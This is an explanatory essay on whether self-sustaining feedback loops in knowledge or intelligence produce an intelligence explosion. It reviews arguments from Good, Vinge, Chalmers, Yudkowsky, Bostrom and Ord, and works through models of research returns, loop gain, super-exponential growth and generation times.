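# Does any self-sustaining feedback loop in human knowledge or intelligence lead to an intelligence explosion?

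## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-driven rise in intelligence far beyond today's human level. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described one in which machines design better machines, and most of the later literature concerns artificial intelligence. Some writers argue more broadly that an explosion depends on a loop in which better intelligence or knowledge produces still better intelligence or knowledge, and that this loop could run through living brains or a community of scientists as well as through computers. If they are right, an explosion could start in several places, and some of the candidate loops have been running for centuries.

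### Positive feedback

A positive feedback loop is a process whose output raises its own later output. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier boosts it, the speaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again, louder. Within a second or so, the sound becomes a howl. "Positive" refers only to the direction of the effect, not to whether the result is desirable.

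Turning the amplifier down doesn't remove the loop. The speaker's sound still reaches the microphone and comes out again, but each pass returns less than went in, so a cough lingers briefly and fades. With the amplifier turned up, the howl grows only until the amplifier has no more power to give. A positive loop can therefore fade or grow rapidly to a limit, and knowing that output feeds back into input is not enough to predict which will happen.

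### The argument in steps

Applied to intelligence and knowledge, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Intelligence and knowledge produce improvements in tools, methods, medicines and much else.
2. Some of those improvements raise intelligence or knowledge.
3. The higher level produces further improvements, some of which raise it again, so the process repeats.
4. If the process sustains itself, it accelerates.
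5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 requires a computer.

The conclusion is that any self-sustaining loop of this kind leads to an intelligence explosion, whatever carries the intelligence.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Printing, for example, is an improvement people invented, and because of it later generations knew more. The third step follows as long as the useful improvements don't run out. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, where "sustains itself" needs a definition. Here a loop is self-sustaining if its growth rate does not fall when every outside input stays fixed. An outside input is anything that drives progress but that the loop did not produce, such as researchers or money that would have come anyway. The condition matters because a process can look self-driven when growing outside inputs are sustaining it. Suppose a laboratory's instruments improve by 10 percent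 a year while its staff doubles every few years. Good instruments do help in building better ones, but if the staff stopped growing, the 10 percent might shrink to 2.

### Where the argument comes from

Good's version of the argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises establish only that the machine could build something better than itself, not how much better, how long the work would take, or whether the next step would be as easy as the last. Good rated the arrival of such a machine within the twentieth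 century only "more probable than not", but he was certain that better designers would lead to an explosion, and later writers have had to repair that inference.

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might get there alone. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so only the biological route might do without it. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification", and the engineer Douglas Engelbart had pursued much the same idea since the early 1960s. Vinge thought it very likely an easier road than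 pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

Vinge argues for a runaway by analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this faster still would be as big a change from humans as humans were from animals. His account of how the runaway might fail to happen is more useful. He wrote that if nobody manages to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance will level off, and people will own very powerful machines that they cannot improve any further. So for Vinge the explosion depends on closing the loop by automating that work, a condition Good had built into the definition of his machine.

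In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) makes the widest claim. He argues that evolution "applies positive feedback" because the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next, and that technology continues biological evolution. He adds a second loop, in which people put more resources into a process such as computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. As evidence, he plots 49 calculators and computers. Their speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

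In the equations behind this argument, which Sandberg sets out in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, but this loop alone produces growth at a constant percentage rate. The rate rises only when Kurzweil multiplies in computing resources, an outside input that he assumes grows exponentially. Sandberg asks why these resources should not depend on knowledge as well, which would make growth faster still.

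An intelligence explosion need not run on computers alone, according to the entry on the singularity in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Humans with computer-augmented brains, or genetically altered humans, might also start one. Only the second group would do so without a computer in the loop. The entry has no separate argument for these cases, which rest on the general idea that a mind that makes itself smarter also gets better at making itself smarter.

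### The proportionality thesis

That general thought depends on an unstated premise about quantity, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made explicit in *The Singularity* by recasting Good's reasoning as an induction. The induction starts with a designer that creates a system more intelligent than itself. If each such system can in turn design one that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, intelligence eventually exceeds any given level. At 10 percent per generation, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. Chalmers calls the "if" condition the proportionality thesis, which states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

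He also says what an opponent should argue, which is that a 10 percent increase in intelligence might make possible only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation would be smarter than the one before, and each gain would come from the previous gain, but the total gain would stay below 22 percent.

Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that people who differ fairly little in design ability differ hugely in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designs a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is good evidence that ability matters for design, but weaker evidence for the thesis, which requires each designer to create a better designer, by a margin at least as large as the previous improvement.

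Chalmers shows that the induction works for any capacity, not only intelligence, if having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. His example is programming ability. Increases in the capacity must also bring increases in others that people care about, and no obstacle, such as war, an energy shortage or reluctance, must stop the designers from using their abilities. He summarises the conditions as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". The correlation could easily be patchy, since a capacity may correlate with skill at calculation but not with wisdom.

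Chalmers is cautious about whether enhanced human brains could produce an intelligence explosion. He lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational enhancement, and agrees that enhanced people might discover enhancements that nobody today could find. But he suspects that anything with a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may set limits of its own. Relying on brains also raises a difficulty for step 5 of the argument. The induction counts generations rather than years, so to get from "eventually" to "soon" Chalmers adds the premise that the new systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. Without computers, intelligence may still increase from one generation to the next, but there would have to be some other reason to expect a loop that runs through living people to be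 quick.

### Which "singularity" this is about

Much of this literature uses the term "the singularity", which has too many meanings. Sandberg counted nine: accelerating change; self-improving technology; an intelligence explosion; the emergence of superintelligence; a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events; a transition to new forms of organisation; a crisis caused by growing complexity; the inflexion point at which progress begins to slow; and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few if any people believe in. Most uses refer to accelerating change, the prediction horizon, or an explosion that leads to superintelligence.

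The argument in steps 1 to 5 begins with self-improving technology, or more generally self-improving knowledge, and ends with an intelligence explosion. Accelerating change is different from both, because a trend can accelerate without a feedback loop, for example when more people go into science. Unpredictability is also different, since people fail to foresee many things that involve no increase in intelligence. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who sorts the field into the same three schools, points out that their bolder versions contradict one another. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of computing progress to 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, cannot also hold that such minds make the future unforeseeable.

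*Against the singularity hypothesis* offers a useful check on claims about an intelligence explosion. Anyone making such a claim should name a quantity and hold that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. People are most often vague about what they mean by "accelerate".

### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After half the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. For the whole board he is owed 18 million trillion, which by Kurzweil's figures would require fields covering twice the area of the Earth. The increase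 from each square to the next is 100 percent throughout.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In the table below, three quantities start at 100 and grow by 10 percent in the first step. After that, the growth rate halves at each step in one column, stays at 10 percent in the next, and rises by ten percentage points at each step in the last.

| Step | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10% every time | 10%, 20%, 30%, … |
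|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 120 | 146 | 240 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 360 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 6,704 |

The quantity growing at a constant 10 percent gains 10 units in the first step and about 24 in the tenth, so in everyday speech it is accelerating, even though its growth rate stays the same. Step 4 of the argument relies on this ambiguity. A self-sustaining loop accelerates in the everyday sense, but the definition guarantees only a steady percentage growth rate.

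Some models go further and reach infinity at a definite date, called a mathematical singularity, where the model must fail. Sandberg compares this to the infinities in theories of gravity, which physicists read as the limits of the theory. A rising percentage growth rate does not imply a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that if a quantity grew by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every future date.

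Percentages also depend on a scale, and it is hard to choose one for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. The steady 10 percent growth in the table, for example, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ord notes that, partly for this reason, recent models of AI progress often track computational efficiency, which has natural units, instead of intelligence.

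### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that feedback leads to an explosion may mean any of three things.

If they mean that every positive loop explodes, they are wrong, and the quiet amplifier and Chalmers's shrinking series are both counterexamples. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, also includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

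Or they may mean that every self-sustaining loop explodes, which is the conclusion of the five steps as they stand. This is closer to the truth but still too strong. A loop that raises the level of knowledge by 2 percent a year indefinitely, with no outside help, is self-sustaining, yet it takes 35 years to double that level and about 116 years to multiply it by ten. Over a thousand years the growth compounds to a factor of roughly 400 million, but few people would call a thousand-year climb an explosion, and the figure assumes that nothing gets in the way. In an older LessWrong definition, the process repeats "until some limit is reached", and the limit is conjectured to lie far above human intelligence. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource. A self-sustaining loop therefore counts as an explosion only if it is fast enough and its ceiling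 is high enough.

The remaining claim, that every strong enough loop explodes, is close to true by definition, because "strong enough" can hardly mean anything except strong enough to explode. LessWrong's entry on the intelligence explosion includes this strength in its definition. An explosion happens if a machine intelligence gets "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period on the work it puts into improving itself. A sceptic can accept this definition and still argue that the returns are slow, patchy or soon over, which is something the two sides can measure.

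The test must set a threshold for the loop's strength that someone could check before an explosion happens. Yudkowsky gives a rough version by comparing the runaway case to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Ideas are harder to count than fissions, which are much alike, because someone first has to decide what counts as one improvement and how much effort went into it. Economists avoid this problem by asking how many times the level of technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They can ask this about AI research, science as a whole or human biology.

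## How strong the returns must be for growth to accelerate

Suppose each pass through a loop returns half of what went in. A push of 1 comes back as 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the total, including the original push, approaches 2. The fraction that comes back on each pass is the loop's gain. With a gain of 0.9 the total is 10, and with a gain of 0.99 it is 100. As long as the gain is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − gain). At exactly 1, every pass adds another full unit, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each pass also adds more than the one before.

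A loop with a gain of 0.9 multiplies every outside push by ten, but it dies away once the pushes stop. A small increase in the gain matters far more when the gain is already close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20.

### The nuclear pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a simple physical example of this sum, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it in Chicago in 1942 from uranium and graphite bricks. The reactor's gain was its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. A rod covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the factor below 1. As the team drew the rod out six inches at a time, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled at a new value, like the sums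 that stop at 2 or 10. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

By then the factor was 1.0006. Growth was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear late, when fragments of the split atoms break down further. Without these late neutrons the factor was only 0.9946, so their delay limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the factor, but how fast it grows depends just as much on the time each pass takes.

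For intelligence, Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a mind gets from reinvesting its improvements in itself. Returns well below the threshold would produce an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that most hard computing problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An investment of 1,000 units of thinking might then return only its logarithm, about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those would raise the return to about 6.915, where it would stay after another round.

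Returns slightly above the threshold would produce an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially. The evidence is that the world economy has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate for many decades. But the population and the number of researchers also grew, so the record doesn't show what the loop would have done if both had stayed fixed.

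The argument that returns are far above the threshold, which would produce the explosion, comes from evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. Yudkowsky calls his evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It also measures how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may differ from how hard it is for a designer to improve minds.

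He is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would pass the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands thinking that well. An intelligent system may also find a way around whatever is holding it back, which uranium can't do with a cadmium rod.

### Effort divided by difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question in a short formula:

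rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, by the system itself or by outsiders. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom gives neither a unit, so we can use the formula to organise an argument but not to settle it.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) works out what the formula implies under different assumptions. If the system's own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel, and intelligence eventually grows linearly, by about the same amount each year, even though the system works harder on itself every year. Benthall thinks rising recalcitrance is plausible because a system would make the easy improvements first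 and then have to search longer for the rest.

Benthall also argues that recalcitrance is high for prediction, a skill that every self-improving system needs. He considers a system that gives each hypothesis a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting probabilities by learning, because they are what it believes before it has learned anything. It can collect better data with no obvious limit, but only by interacting with the outside world.

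These limits are good reasons to doubt that a program on fixed hardware could improve forever by rewriting itself, but they leave open how far it could get before reaching them. A system that bought more hardware and ran experiments would also escape the limits on speed and data, at some cost. Benthall accepts that the argument isn't decisive.

### The power-law equation

The formula becomes easier to work with once effort and difficulty have definite shapes. If effort rises as one power of intelligence and recalcitrance as another, only the difference between the two exponents matters. Let A be the level of knowledge, technology or capability that the loop improves, and p that difference:

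dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time, and the constant k scales that rate. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which rises as A grows if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A never stops increasing, but it eventually falls behind every exponential. It follows a straight line when p = 0, and when p = 0.5 it ends up growing as the square of time. When p = 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises along with A, and A becomes infinite at a definite date. If A starts at A₀, the solution for every p other than 1 is

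A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

In the table below, A starts at 1 in every column and grows at an initial rate of 10 percent a year.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

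After five years, the highest column is less than 20 percent above the lowest, so anyone with imprecise measurements would struggle to tell which equation A follows.

Economists have often chosen equations that rule out the last column. Sandberg reviews one argument that only p = 1 is plausible, because knowledge would become infinite in the future if p were above 1 and would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past if p were below 1. He replies that this argument requires the equation to hold for all time, which nobody should expect of such an abstract model. Steady growth in models of this kind is an assumption, so it is not evidence against an explosion.

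### Improvement that follows the logarithm

In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten gave an example of a much weaker loop on the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. He supposed that a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. A smarter version of the machine then improves itself by more per year than a less smart one, but after a time T its intelligence still grows only as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. If intelligence starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, the growth rate falls to about 5.8 percent when intelligence reaches 200 and to 1.5 percent when it reaches 1,000.

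Felten takes this case seriously because of computer chess. The standard measure of a chess player's strength is the Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms rose exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, designers that improved exponentially would make only steady progress.

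The chess record is ambiguous because, as Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same programs improved exponentially on that measure. Neither scale measures how much a better designer speeds up the design of the next machine, which the argument depends on. Felten's example is still a counterexample to Good, since every machine in it designs a better one and no explosion follows.

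### The standard model of research

The exponent p lumps effort and difficulty together. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress that separates them:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and δ sets its productivity. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when research effort rises. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that λ is at most 1 and β is above 0. The reason for a positive β is that researchers can find each idea only once. AI researchers, for example, have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

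Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above 0, this rate falls as A rises. With β at 0.5, it halves every time A quadruples. Knowledge still helps research in this case, because the same researchers add more to A each year than they did the year before, but these additions grow more slowly than A itself.

If L keeps growing at a rate n, A settles at a steady growth rate of (λ/β) × n. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 2, for example, and the research force grows by 3 percent a year, A grows by 6 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this relation is why researchers usually use historical growth rates to judge whether a loop would explode.

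Now let the loop supply all the labour, so that L rises in proportion to A. For AI research this would mean that software twice as efficient lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power-law equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates only if p is above 1, which requires λ to exceed β, or equivalently r to exceed 1. Tadepalli explains that when r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles A, which is more than enough to double the effort again. When r is below 1, each round of progress produces less than the next round needs.

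The threshold of 1 means something different for research returns than for the nuclear pile. The pile's factor was the number of new neutrons per neutron, and holding it slightly above 1 gave exponential growth. Research returns, r, are measured in doublings per doubling, so growth is already exponential at r = 1 and super-exponential above it. Bostrom's formula with constant recalcitrance has λ = 1 and β = 1, so r is exactly 1. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as Benthall suggests it might, β is 2 and r falls to 0.5.

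Fully automating research therefore isn't enough to make growth accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticise writers who treat the full automation of AI research as sufficient. If r is 0.8, a fully automated laboratory will make slower and slower progress in percentage terms.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p. This exponent and the returns to research effort both have their threshold at 1, but their values otherwise differ. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the returns to research effort are 5 and Ord's r is 1.8.

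### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes one year. The growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1), so it changes by a factor of 2^(p−1) each time A doubles. At r = 1.2 this factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows how many years it takes to complete a given number of doublings.

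| Doublings | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 100.9 | 20 | 7.2 |

Twenty doublings amount to a millionfold increase. At r = 1.2, they take a little over seven years, and infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years, at which point the mathematical singularity occurs. Real progress must depart from this path before then, if only because each doubling would eventually have to take less than a second. At r = 0.8, the same millionfold increase takes a century.

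The example needs λ = 1.2, which is above the usual limit, and I chose it to keep the arithmetic simple.

With λ = 1 and β = 5/6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and the series of doublings ends after 9.2 years. So r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on β.

### When the loop does only part of the work

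Few loops supply all their own labour. Suppose the loop does a share f of the research work, and outside labour L, growing at a rate n, does the rest. A simple way to combine them is L^(1−f) A^f, in which a 1 percent increase in what the loop supplies raises total research work by f percent. This assumes that each kind of labour can partly replace the other, which is too generous where some tasks need a particular input. Putting the combination into the standard model and dividing by A gives the growth rate, g:

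g = δ L^(λ(1−f)) A^(λf−β)

For g to stay constant, the push from rising L must cancel the drag from rising A. Since L grows at the rate n and A at the rate g, this requires λ(1−f)n = (β−λf)g, and therefore

g = λ(1−f)n / (β−λf)

Dividing the top and bottom by β turns this into r(1−f)n × 1/(1−fr). The first factor is the direct effect of growth in outside labour. The second is the sum from the start of this section, 1/(1 − gain), where the gain, called the loop gain, is f × r.

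When λ = 1 and r = 5, A grows at 5n without the loop. If the loop does 10 percent of the work, the gain is 0.5 and A grows at 9n. At 19 percent, the gain is 0.95 and A grows at 81n. At 20 percent, the gain is 1 and there is no steady growth rate. If outside labour grows by 1 percent a year (n = 1 percent), the three steady rates are 5, 9 and 81 percent a year.

At a gain of exactly 1, if outside labour stays fixed, A grows exponentially and the loop just sustains itself. If outside labour keeps growing, the growth rate of A keeps rising too, much as in Kurzweil's equations, where growing computing resources speed up a loop that would otherwise grow at a constant rate. At a gain above 1, growth accelerates even with outside labour fixed. For this to happen, the loop must do more than 1/r of the work, which is 20 percent at r = 5, half at r = 2 and 83 percent at r = 1.2. If r is below 1, no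 share is large enough.

At a gain of 0.95, growth of 81 percent a year still depends on a growing supply of outside labour, although it would look like a runaway. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also distinguishes fast growth from self-sustaining growth, using a "recursive reproduction number". This is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify themselves when it exceeds 1. In the equation for g, ignoring delays, the number equals the loop gain, λf/β. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing it, and a loop that has just passed 1 may at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

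A loop that falls slightly short of 1 fails the strict test for being self-sustaining, but it can still produce what most people would call an explosion. Suppose the outside labour in the 81 percent case stopped growing. The growth rate would fall, but only in inverse proportion to A^0.01, so A would double a hundred times before the rate halved. That would take more than a century, and A would be enormous long before then.

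Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold with a method that also works for longer loops. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and the strengths of separate loops add up. In the equation above, existing knowledge contributes 1 − β and the labour from the loop contributes λf. Growth accelerates if their sum exceeds 1, which is equivalent to f × r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change as A rises, so growth may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

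### Faster than exponential without a singularity

With a power law, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power law and not from acceleration itself. Let the rate of progress be any positive function F of the level, so that dA/dt = F(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time dA/F(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

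t* = ∫ dA/F(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if the integral is finite. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it rises. For F(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

If F(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Starting from 10, A reaches 100 after about 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after another 0.69 and 100 million after 0.69 more, doubling its number of zeros each time. If the logarithm is squared, so that F(A) = A(log A)², A grows from 10 to infinity in about 0.43 units of time.

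Sandberg reports that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had already found much the same boundary. Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity because he doubted that a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. Ord suggests that progress might follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in continuous equations, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push a loop out of it. The zone becomes much wider once each turn of the loop takes a definite time.

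Felten ruled out faster-than-exponential growth on the ground that the growth rate can't become infinite. That is an argument against a singularity, but it leaves other super-exponential growth possible. If A grows at a rate of A log A, for example, it eventually outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite.

A singularity also depends less on the choice of scale than acceleration does. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, but if A becomes infinite on a certain date, log A does too. Ord notes an exception for measures with a natural maximum. For example, a machine's average time between failures can go to infinity while its reliability only reaches 100 percent.

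The integral covers every level above the present one, so measurements over a limited range can't establish whether a singularity lies ahead. Progress could be slow at one level and much faster higher up, or the reverse. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He recommends also tracking how the exponent changes as A rises.

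## How long each turn takes and where growth stops

In the equations for A, every improvement feeds back at once. In a real loop, an improvement has to go all the way round before it can help produce the next one. Ord points out that if the howling microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often don't notice such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. If a laboratory trains a new AI system every six months, its progress also comes in steps, but these are long enough to change what kinds of growth are possible.

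A loop's generation time is how long one full turn takes, from an improvement to the next one it makes possible. The same gain can produce slow or very fast growth depending on this time, as with the neutrons in Fermi's pile. Epidemiologists need to know the generation time for the same reason, as *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains. If each case infects R others and every generation takes a time T, the number of new cases grows at a rate of ln(R)/T.

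In Burtsev's model of AI research, the same expression limits how fast a gain can grow. An improvement in AI improves research only after a delay. Above the threshold for self-amplification, adding staff or computers makes a small gain grow faster, but its growth rate never exceeds ln(R)/T, where R is now his recursive reproduction number and T is the delay. With R = 2 and the half-year delay he uses for illustration, the gain can double at most once every half-year.

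### Why fixed turns never reach infinity

Let A_n be the level after n turns, and let each turn add an amount F that depends on the level so far:

A_(n+1) = A_n + F(A_n)

If F(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time in the smooth version of this equation. If each turn takes one unit instead, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles with each turn, which is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every turn.

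Ord argues that a loop with a fixed generation time can never produce a singularity, however much each turn adds. Before any given date, the loop has completed only a finite number of turns, and each turn adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The argument also works if the turns vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some positive minimum.

A's doubling time can keep shrinking towards zero without A becoming infinite at any date. Suppose each turn takes a year, and successive turns multiply A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then about six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. A is still finite at the end of every year because each turn takes a year, although someone who extended the trend in doubling times might expect A to become infinite at a definite date.

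The same answer holds for a smooth curve if today's rate of progress depends only on the level of A one generation time ago. Over the next stretch of that length, the rate depends on levels that A has already reached, so it stays finite and adds a finite amount. The same is true of each stretch after that. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes this argument, which is called the method of steps. The minimum delay must hold for the shortest route round the loop, not just the average one. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) proves that a quantity can still become infinite when feedback arrives over a spread of delays, some of them very short.

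### What a singularity requires

If turns can get shorter without limit, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the times taken by all the turns add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the turns add up without limit.

If the times add up without limit, only finitely many turns fit before any date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many turns. If the times have a finite total but the gains add up without limit, A passes every level before the date on which the infinite series of turns ends, because passing any given level takes only finitely many turns, and those all finish before that date.

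Even if each turn is shorter than the last, an endless series of turns may not fit into a finite time. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit. The third and fourth turns together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and each later group with twice as many turns as the one before.

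A stepwise loop can reach a singularity even if its gains never grow. Adding 1 on every turn is enough, so whether a singularity occurs depends almost entirely on how fast the turns shorten.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

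2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years the computers would be infinitely fast, because each turn doubles their speed and infinitely many turns fit into that time.

The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling needed 50 percent more work than the last, the turns would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the series would end after eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much work as the last, every turn would take two years and there would be no singularity. The example also assumes that only thinking takes time, but somebody has to build the new chips, and a factory doesn't run twice as fast just because its designers think twice as fast.

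Yudkowsky put forward a version of the same example in the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computing power is not the same as being smart, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two years, measured in the researchers' own sped-up time. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback. He did not think it was plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

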